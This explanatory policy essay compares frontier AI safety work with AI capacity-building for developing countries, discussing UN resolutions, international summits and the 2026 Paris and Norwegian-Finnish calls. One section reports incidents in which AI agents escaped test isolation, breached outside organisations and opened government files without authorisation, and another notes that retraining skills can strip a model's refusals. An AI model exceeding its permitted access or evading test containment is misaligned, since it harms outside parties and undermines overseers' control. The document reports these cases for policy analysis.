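# Frontier AI safety and AI capacity-building for developing countries in international policy

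## What frontier safety and AI capacity-building mean in international policy

Since 2023, governments have pursued two aims in international talks on artificial intelligence. They want to limit severe harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. Governments also want developing countries (low- and middle-income countries) to have the laboratories, computing power and skills to use AI and to shape it. Diplomats often write both aims into the same resolution. Policymakers and researchers disagree about whether devoting money and attention to AI in developing countries helps make frontier AI safer or takes resources away from work that would.

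### What each aim pays for

Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, such as large cyberattacks, help with weapons, or loss of human control. Its core is evaluation, in which specialists test whether a model could, for instance, help an amateur break into a bank's network. They do this before the model's release if the developer allows it. Several governments employ such specialists in AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. This work depends on access to models as well as money. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced in November 2023 that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found that few details were given. Evaluations help determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of capability or danger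 that a developer or government sets in advance. If it has, the developer is supposed to add protections or hold the model back.

Sunak made his announcement at a summit at Bletchley Park, which British officials had focused narrowly on frontier models. Delegates discussed misuse by non-state actors, unexpected capabilities, "rogue" AI that escapes its developers' control, and the effects of AI spreading through society, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The last topic caused the most argument. It includes bias and job losses, which mostly fall outside the field of frontier safety.

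AI capacity-building is funding and help that give a country the compute, data, skills and institutions to use, adapt, test and govern AI. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General divided these needs into "foundations" and "enablers". The foundations include compute, data sets, models and skills. The enablers include national strategies, international cooperation and training for the officials who write and enforce rules. He also sorted countries into five tiers, from tier 0, "AI nascent", to tier 4, "AI developers". In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

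Consider a hypothetical grant from a donor government to a university in Africa to open an AI lab. AI4D, a programme funded mainly by Britain and Canada, makes roughly similar grants. The hypothetical grant might pay for a small cluster of chips or time on a cloud service, doctoral students, the collection of speech and text in local languages, and short courses for the national regulator's staff. It would fall under tier 1 on the Secretary-General's scale, the stage at which universities and government institutions house a country's basic compute.

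Nothing in the grant is close to frontier AI. In September 2024 the UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models. That count must not include China as a developing country, since *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) puts China's share of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters at 15%. The Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries compute that even the richest struggle to get, and proposed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide".

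The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, took a similar position in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel advised that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and that they can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented compute and well-chosen local data. The lab would probably start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This cheaper route may still create dependence. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that UN plans for spreading AI rely on private investment and so risk tying developing countries more closely to the companies that already dominate the field. A lab that receives its grant as credit with a single cloud company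 would be a clear example of such dependence.

Some capacity-building is itself safety work. Safety capacity is the part of a country's AI capacity that lets it test systems, respond to incidents and enforce rules, and poor countries have little of it. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Training a regulator's staff or testing a chatbot in Yoruba builds safety capacity, while training a model to spot crop disease builds another kind of AI capacity. One grant can cover both, which is partly why totals for "AI capacity-building" are hard to interpret.

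### Where governments discuss the two aims

Governments began hosting a series of AI summits in 2023, and the UN has since added a summit and two standing bodies of its own.

- Bletchley Park, November 2023: the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit, on the "particular safety risks" that participants saw at the frontier, in the words that the Centre for Future Generations quotes.
- Seoul, May 2024: South Korea hosted the second summit, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, one of the early achievements that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit to the series.
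- Paris, February 2025: France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda.
- New Delhi, February 2026: India's AI Impact Summit produced a declaration on sharing AI's benefits, signed by 86 countries and two international organisations and without concrete commitments, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026).
- Bridgetown, 23 November 2026: Barbados and the UN co-hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety and called for talks on a shared framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported.
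- The safety institutes' network, formed in 2024: government testing bodies use it to compare methods.
- The UN Scientific Panel: its members assess the research on AI for all governments, and published their first report on 1 July 2026.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: governments, companies, academics and civil society meet once a year, for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

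The UN bodies exist partly because so many governments had no seat elsewhere. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the "global South", belonged to none. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, went further at Bridgetown, saying that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. That can hardly be literally true, because UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but the Advisory Body's count also suggests that many countries have been left out.

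### What the UN resolutions ask for

General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, but they set the vocabulary diplomats use in debate. "Safe" has a much wider meaning at the UN than it had at the Bletchley summit.

The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). More than 120 other states backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The resolution covers only non-military AI. Its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy systems includes reliability, explainability, ethics, human rights and privacy, and requires systems to be "sustainable development oriented". A government can therefore support safe AI at the UN without taking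 a position on frontier models.

The resolution contains requests on both aims. In paragraph 4, the Assembly "calls upon" states to assist developing countries with training, financing, technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, and help in using data and compute. Our university lab would fit easily under this paragraph. Paragraph 6 lists measures that a safety institute would recognise: testing and risk mitigation before deployment, ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities and incidents, and investment in safeguards, including physical security. For these, the Assembly only "encourages" states to act, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. "Calls upon" is the firmer verb in UN drafting, so the resolution makes a stronger request for assistance than for testing, even though the United States sponsored it as a safety text.

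China proposed resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It drew over 140 co-sponsors and unanimous support on 1 July 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The Assembly asks for more financing and technical assistance for developing countries, guided by the recipients' needs and priorities. It lists possible forms of help, from staff training to "voluntary joint international research laboratories" and capacity-building centres. The resolution includes safety as a general aim (to minimise AI's risks) and as a property that systems should have. Member states also noted the benefits and potential risks of open models. However, none of the fifteen operative paragraphs calls for testing models before release. The resolution reaffirms 78/265,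 so the two are formally compatible, and many states supported both.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future. Its AI section puts the two aims side by side. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, sets out four commitments:

- to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
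- to make countries' approaches to governance compatible;
- to help build capacities, especially in developing countries, "to access, develop, use and govern" AI;
- to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The word "govern" makes regulators part of capacity. The Compact also committed states to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. It asked the Secretary-General for financing options, which led to his proposal for a global capacity-building fund.

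The UN General Assembly gave the two bodies their mandates on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. They synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs. The Panel can therefore tell governments that a class of models is dangerous, but it has no mandate to inspect models or to tell governments to restrict them.

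The Dialogue's mandate lists seven topics, of which the first is safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the second is capacity gaps in developing countries. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the 2027 session will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, for use in a later review of the Compact. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources and asked donors for voluntary contributions, for example towards travel from developing countries.

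The Assembly allowed the dialogue up to two days a year in total, less than the Advisory Body had recommended. The Advisory Body wanted it to meet twice a year, and suggested that one meeting could focus more on opportunities and the other more on risks.

### How the lab could help or hinder frontier safety

When both aims share a two-day meeting, they compete for attention. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers gathered before the first Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Ranking forces a choice, so this shows what governments would take up first, not that they would drop safety. Critics have complained both that frontier safety lost attention and that it took attention from other issues. *What Comes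 After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, charges that Paris abandoned Bletchley's caution for "boosterism", which is different from aid to poor countries. At Bletchley, civil society groups felt pushed aside because they thought frontier risk was crowding out bias and discrimination.

Competition for money is harder to establish. Buying chips for the lab leaves less money for an evaluator in London only if both would be funded from the same budget, and often they would not. Official development assistance, which is government aid that meets the OECD's rules, must have the welfare of developing countries as its main aim, so a minister who cancels the lab does not automatically free the money for a safety institute.

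The lab might also add to risk. Its students learn to adapt open-weight models, and someone who can retrain a model to give medical advice in Hausa has most of the skills needed to remove its refusals. CSIS reported that delegates at Bletchley were wary of open models because nobody can withdraw them once a dangerous capability is discovered. Yet the Secretary-General recommends open and shared models as the affordable option for poor countries. It is unclear how much risk the grant itself adds, since anyone with an internet connection can download the same model.

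The lab might instead reduce risk by exposing gaps in a model's safety protections. Users can get around these protections more easily in some languages with little digital text than in English, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the Panel's work. Native speakers can build test sets that expose such gaps, but a developer in California has few of them on staff. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked for stronger capacity to test AI safety in local contexts, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). However, the lab's findings improve frontier safety only if the developer receives them and acts on them.

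Finally, the grant might secure cooperation. A donor could offer the lab on condition that the host government reports serious AI incidents or adopts common testing rules. This is a form of benefit-sharing, which means giving countries access to models, compute or revenue, sometimes in return for accepting safety rules. The Advisory Body described a looser link, hoping that a global fund would promote "habits of cooperation". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, took a stricter line at Bridgetown, arguing that access to markets should depend on agreement to a set of AI security principles, dpa-AFX reported. The value of any such deal depends on how much frontier safety needs the cooperation of countries that build no frontier models. The Advisory Body thought their cooperation mattered a lot, because rules with gaps invite a race to the bottom and incidents cross borders.

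People who assess grants like this one tend to take one of four positions. Some want international safety talks to stay focused on the most advanced models, where they expect severe harm to originate, and would leave aid ministries to fund the lab. Others put development first because they think missing out on AI is the more pressing danger for a country with little compute and few engineers. A third group treats safety capacity as part of development and would fund the lab to test systems as well as build them. A fourth proposes giving developing countries compute and training in return for safety commitments from their governments.

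## The case for keeping safety talks on the most advanced models

People who want international safety talks to stay focused on frontier AI do not necessarily oppose aid for AI in developing countries. They disagree with the other camps mainly about who should negotiate what, and where.

### Why a small negotiation might work

The case begins with the fact that few organisations build frontier models. António Guterres said at Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI, dpa-AFX reported, though he does not favour a narrow agenda himself. If severe harm begins with these companies, negotiators who want pre-release testing need the consent of a few firms and the governments that can regulate them. Another hundred governments could add political weight, but most have no frontier developer to regulate.

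Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, made a version of this argument in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he said the danger lay in the leading laboratories, which he described as in a "cutthroat race" to build something smarter than themselves. He wanted them to slow down until scientists broadly agreed that they could proceed safely. He said some executives have also asked for a slowdown, but competition prevents any of them from slowing down alone. He thought investors could do little, because companies preparing to go public can easily replace their money. On this view, the job of slowing the laboratories down falls to governments.

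Tallinn wants safety talks to have a narrow subject but involve a large coalition of countries. He argued that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the countries leading in AI, and could make them accept limits if it understood the danger.

The second consideration is that time is limited. Speakers at the New Delhi session agreed that the next 12 to 24 months were a critical window for safety governance, before capabilities outgrow the methods for evaluating and controlling them. The UN's Global Dialogue has only two days a year, which leaves little time for that work. Expertise is also scarce. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary on the Paris summit, argues that talks on severe risk need technical and security specialists close at hand. In 2025 he thought Britain and the United States had the strongest such expertise.

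Other forums deal with development, and British officials gave roughly this reason for Bletchley's narrow scope. According to CSIS, they said that the G7's Hiroshima Process, the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI governance or involved advanced economies, so a summit on frontier safety with countries from every region would fill a gap. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that Bletchley complemented the work the UN and the G20 were already doing on benefit-sharing and the wider social effects of AI.

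Companies also have a commercial reason to bring AI to developing countries. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the "global South". Microsoft earns money when AI spreads and earns nothing directly from finding that a model is too dangerous to release. It is therefore reasonable to spend scarce diplomatic effort on safety, where companies have less financial incentive to act, though this argument is weaker for countries where few customers can pay.

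Finally, a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who directs the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told the same New Delhi session that the harms range from psychological damage to children to "loss of human control altogether". Because these harms cross borders, he said, governments must coordinate so that they "don't originate anywhere". On this reasoning, people in Malawi gain from a rule that binds a laboratory in California, even if no Malawian helped to write it. Russell did not draw that conclusion, and he praised India for championing the idea that everyone on Earth should have a say.

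### Whether wider agendas weakened the summits

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a wider agenda did real damage at the Paris summit in February 2025. France expanded the summit's focus to innovation and economic opportunity, and by his account the organisers left almost no room for risk. Other organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that grew out of Bletchley, was discussed in a back room. Britain refused to sign the final statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

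He then warned India, the next host, against combining extreme risk with AI acceleration, diversity, inclusivity and social harms. These issues are "better understood separately", he wrote. He argued that combining them would set the groups concerned with each issue against one another and at best produce weak results on every issue. He also thought that a narrow focus on the most advanced models would win support in Washington more easily, because it would not require broad regulation across society.

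He argues persuasively that safety lost its place in Paris, but it was replaced by investment, not aid. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and discussion of present-day harms was also muted. The closest thing to evidence against an inclusive agenda is the American refusal to sign the statement, which many observers attribute partly to its language on diversity and inclusivity.

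The New Delhi summit is a better test of the claim about development, because India did put sharing benefits first. The summit's declaration was as vague as Ó hÉigeartaigh would have predicted, but texts that dozens of governments can accept tend to be vague whatever their subject.

### The incidents of 2026

Early warnings about loss of control relied largely on forecasts. By September 2026, the leaders behind the Norwegian-Finnish call (described below) could write that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They named no cases, but several match their description.

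In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In another case, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal.

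The Australian case is the clearest example of an American company's system failing in a way that affected a foreign government. In the other two, the trouble began during testing, before any customer was involved, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. None of the three was a catastrophe, and none is known to have affected a developing country. They support the claim that control can fail inside a handful of companies and affect outsiders, but they do not show how bad such failures could become.

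### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. Støre said that he was responding to concerns from AI companies themselves, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three demands:

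- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

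Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. The comparison is ambitious because, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Governments would still have to negotiate everything the institution needs to work.

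Twenty-two leaders signed at first, representing twenty states and the European Commission. Five of those states are usually counted as developing countries: Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

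The second demand includes a limited form of capacity-building, since access to expertise and trusted evaluation is safety capacity. A regulator in Nairobi could use it to learn whether a model is safe to allow into a hospital, but that access would not pay for a chip cluster or a doctoral student. The leaders also said that governments should strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they did not ask governments to close the gap and promised no money.

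### The Paris Call

Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in person and by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the resulting text as laying the foundations for safe adoption. The text builds on the Norwegian-Finnish call and on commitments companies made at Seoul, but this time companies signed the same document as governments.

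The full version, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three sets of commitments. The first is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and benchmarking tools.

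The second set concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use goes further than the September text, and it matters because the summer's break-ins happened during internal tests. Governments recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A country harmed by a foreign model would have an interest in such rules.

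The third set covers early warning. The signatories commit to share information on serious incidents and to explore whether they need a new mechanism for cooperation. Governments also promise whistleblowers a safe channel for reporting systemic risks.

The September signatories, Støre and Stubb's group, had demanded mandatory testing before deployment. In Paris, developers agreed only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), and the Paris signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

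The Dutch list of 9 November names nine companies and nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sierra Leone is the only developing country among them. Support then grew quickly. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

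The signatories never mention capacity-building, compute for poor countries or development finance. They want advanced AI to be "widely available to all" and existing networks of testing bodies to make evaluation methods and results "accessible to countries across different regions". If the repository appears, our university lab could download the test protocols, but it would need its own staff and hardware to run them.

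Two of the signatories soon handled the two aims separately. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, after a meeting on 12 November, ministers planned closer cooperation between their testing bodies. In a separate item, they listed capacity-building among the areas where British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce each other. This is close to what supporters of a narrow agenda want, although here too the ministers committed no funds to capacity-building.

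The Paris Call also tests Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction about Washington, which has not held up so far. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. A narrow agenda is supposed to win over the few actors who matter most, but this one attracted OpenAI and Anthropic without either of the leading AI powers. The American government does join small groups when the subject suits it. It leads Pax Silica, a ten-country effort to secure AI supply chains whose members include India, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The obstacle may therefore be the content of safety rules more than the breadth of the agenda.

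### Whether a small group has the right to decide

Critics of the narrow approach say that a few governments and companies have no right to decide matters that affect everyone. At Bletchley, civil society groups argued that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety. Most of the groups in London for the summit had no invitation, so they met separately at the British Library. The Paris Call is more open to this criticism because the companies signed as parties to rules that would apply to them. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the European Union, which regulates many of these firms, had no official representative on the participant list.

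Governments outside the group have their own complaint, since many were not included in earlier AI initiatives either. Eileen Donahoe, a former American ambassador who moderated the New Delhi session, said that middle powers and "global majority" states could not be treated as peripheral, because they can pool resources and use their markets as leverage. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told the same session that "trust is built through inclusion" and objective evidence.

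Supporters can answer that talks limited to the most advanced models can still include many countries. Britain invited nine countries from outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI to Bletchley, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines. Both autumn texts remain open to new signatories. Britain also plans to give AI a prominent place at the G20 during its presidency in 2027, which would bring in several large developing countries. And if the danger is as urgent as supporters believe, waiting for every government to agree will also harm people.

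This answer meets part of the objection, since Bletchley disproved the claim that a safety meeting must exclude poor countries. But signing a French-led declaration gave Sierra Leone less influence than helping to draft it would have, and the right to join later does not let a country change what the first signatories chose to discuss. Both texts offer little recourse to a government that thinks the list of severe risks is incomplete.

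### Whether other countries would apply the rules

The other objection is that rules written by a few governments may have no effect where other governments lack the means or the will to apply them. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, told the New Delhi session that standards without an agency to enforce them stay "strong on paper". The Paris signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so a country with no such authority gets little from that promise. Even among the signatories, Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

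The case for focusing on the most advanced models is fairly strong when it comes to testing. A developer that evaluates a model properly before release protects users in every country where it sells the model, whether or not those countries have passed a law on AI. Voluntary rules from a small group can also spread somewhat beyond it. The G7's Hiroshima process began with seven rich countries, and Cormann said that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on their practices under its code of conduct. That number is modest, but there are few frontier developers.

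Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, would skip the worldwide agreement. He argued that negotiating one takes years while companies carry on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The European Union and the United States could act now, he said, by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. His proposal fits the narrow case better than either call does, because it needs only the authorities that already have power over the developers. But it depends entirely on their willingness to use that power, and developing countries could not force them to.

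The reply works less well for the other things the signatories want. Open-weight models can end up on servers in countries that never agreed to any rules. Incident reporting is harder still to confine to a few countries. A hospital will not report an incident to an early-warning system if nobody in the country can tell a misbehaving AI agent from an ordinary computer fault. Gill argued similarly before Bridgetown that developers may build models in a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere" and many countries cannot deal with it when it arrives. A few governments could therefore agree on how to test frontier models without settling anything about aid, but to build a worldwide warning system they would have to help other countries take part.

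## The case for putting development first

People who put development first value AI capacity in poor countries whether or not it also helps build a warning system for frontier models. They think a shortage of compute, data and trained staff already harms a country, and that international talks should treat it at least as urgently as the risks from the most advanced models. Few of them oppose frontier safety. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued at the Bridgetown summit, which she co-hosted, that countries everywhere should be able to develop, test and apply AI as they see fit, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She also said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

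### Why exclusion may be the nearer harm

Governments have made this argument since the first summit. At Bletchley, the Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui said governments should "increase the representation and voice of developing countries in global AI governance" and close the capacity gap, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. He also called for AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable at the same summit, was less sure that open release could continue for large models. China is in an unusual position because it has its own frontier developers and would supply technology to other countries.

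India took up the theme when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an AI Now Institute essay, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) describe Indian officials' promises to "give voice to the Global South" and democratise AI resources. They think India also wanted to lead a technological non-aligned movement, although it still depends on large technology companies for much of its infrastructure. António Guterres told the summit that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" and warned that, without investment, many countries would be "logged out of the AI age" (UN India, 2026).

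Much of the argument is about timing. A health ministry with three data specialists, for example, would know that it cannot check the diagnostic software a vendor is offering this year. It could not know whether a frontier model will help someone make a weapon in 2028, and it could do little to prevent that. The UN's AI Advisory Body made a related point that not every society needs computer scientists who build models, but a country that buys or borrows AI still needs people who understand what it can and cannot do.

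Supporters also expect the gap to widen if nobody acts. "The longer we wait, the harder that concentration sets," Guterres said of the compute, data and talent held by a handful of companies and countries, in his opening speech in Geneva in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). For example, an AI product works less well for people missing from its training data, so fewer of them use it and the company learns little more about them. At Bridgetown, Mottley asked for immediate investment in local infrastructure, diverse data sets and training, warning that inequality would grow if a few wealthy regions kept the capacity to develop and govern AI, according to TechCentral.ie.

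Some African researchers also complain that the safety agenda leaves out their problems. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* argues that global safety talks often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore harms already common in their regions, such as AI-enabled targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The think tank wants developers and deployers held accountable from a system's design through monitoring after release. It called the governance commitments made at the New Delhi summit "minimal and operationally thin".

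This complaint is a clearer argument for working on different safety problems than for adopting AI faster. Wider access to AI could easily increase targeted hate if the regulator has no staff to deal with it.

### What delay costs

In Geneva, Guterres argued for urgency by comparing AI with older technologies. Penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, he said, and electricity took a century and is still arriving, but AI "does not have to wait". He described a mother in a rural clinic whose scan is read in minutes, so doctors catch her cancer in time, and a smallholder who plants using the same forecasts as the biggest agribusiness. The Advisory Body calls forgone benefits "missed uses" and attributes them to a lack of trust, gaps in capacity and ineffective governance.

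These are examples, and Guterres did not estimate how much harm delay causes. An estimate would have to compare AI with whatever else the money could buy. Suppose a scan-reading tool would find 100 treatable cancers a year that a country's clinics now miss. A five-year delay would mean 500 missed diagnoses if the money did nothing else to find those cancers, but only 100 if it paid for nurses who found 80 of them each year. If the clinics had no scanners or surgeons, the delay would make almost no difference, because nobody could have used the tool. The Advisory Body calls AI "no panacea" and basic infrastructure a prerequisite.

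The comparison with penicillin also assumes that the product works. Doctors knew what penicillin did, whereas a diagnostic model that performs well on patients in London may do worse on patients in Lusaka. Guterres himself complained in the same speech that AI had reached children before anyone asked what it would do to them, and he noted that we do not let medicines reach a child until they are proven safe. Time spent testing a tool may save lives. The argument from delay is therefore persuasive for a tested tool held up by something a donor could supply, such as a power line or a trained technician, but much weaker for AI in general.

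### Who writes the rules

Countries that cannot build or test AI tend to take their rules from those that can. UN officials said at the opening of the Global Dialogue that countries with advanced AI sectors had mostly shaped the existing frameworks, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences had the least say (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026).

This happens partly through technical standards. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. Standards are usually voluntary, but buyers write them into contracts and regulators copy them into law. A government with no engineers to send to the drafting committees sees the standards only once they are finished. The committees have considerable freedom because, the Advisory Body found, even basic terms such as "fairness"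 and "safety" have no agreed definitions.

Adopting rules from abroad can be sensible. Most countries do not write their own aircraft safety rules, and their passengers are better off as a result. Guterres argued similarly for AI in Geneva, saying that when countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology". But imported rules can omit something that matters locally, and a country without its own testers may not find out until people are hurt.

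### How many countries are excluded

Two numbers come up repeatedly in this debate, and they count different things. The first is the Advisory Body's figure of 118 countries, from September 2024. The UN's AI Advisory Body chose seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles and the G20's AI principles, both from 2019;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024;
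- a 2022 ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI;
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers;
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul ministerial declaration of 2024.

It then checked which countries had endorsed the relevant texts. Membership in the European Union or the African Union alone did not count as involvement. The 118 countries that were party to none of the seven are very unevenly distributed.

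| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The number of excluded countries depends heavily on which initiatives the Advisory Body counted. The G7, the G20 and the OECD all restrict their membership, so most poor countries could not have joined even if they had wanted to. Supporters of the development case would say that this is their complaint. But the Advisory Body left out regional efforts, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The Assembly adopted those resolutions without a vote, so including either one would have brought the number of excluded countries close to zero.

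The figure is also out of date. In February 2026, 86 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, but only 75 had been party to any of the seven initiatives, so at least eleven of the signatories were probably new. The safety summits did not cause most of the exclusion either. At least three of the six African countries in the sample (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

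The second number comes from Guterres, who said that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 Dialogue had never joined a discussion of AI. He was describing past participation in talks among countries that attended one meeting, whereas the Advisory Body counted endorsements of documents across all 193 UN members. In his opening speech at the Dialogue, Guterres had said only that "most nations" had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. The two totals are close enough that 111 may be the number of the Advisory Body's 118 countries that went to Geneva, but that is a guess. The Advisory Body's figure is safer to cite.

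Neither number measures influence, since a government can sign a declaration that its diplomats had no part in drafting. Research ICT Africa distinguishes strategic from symbolic participation. The counts establish that most developing countries were missing from the main AI initiatives outside the UN up to 2024, but not that those countries would have written different rules.

### Whether large companies gain from both aims

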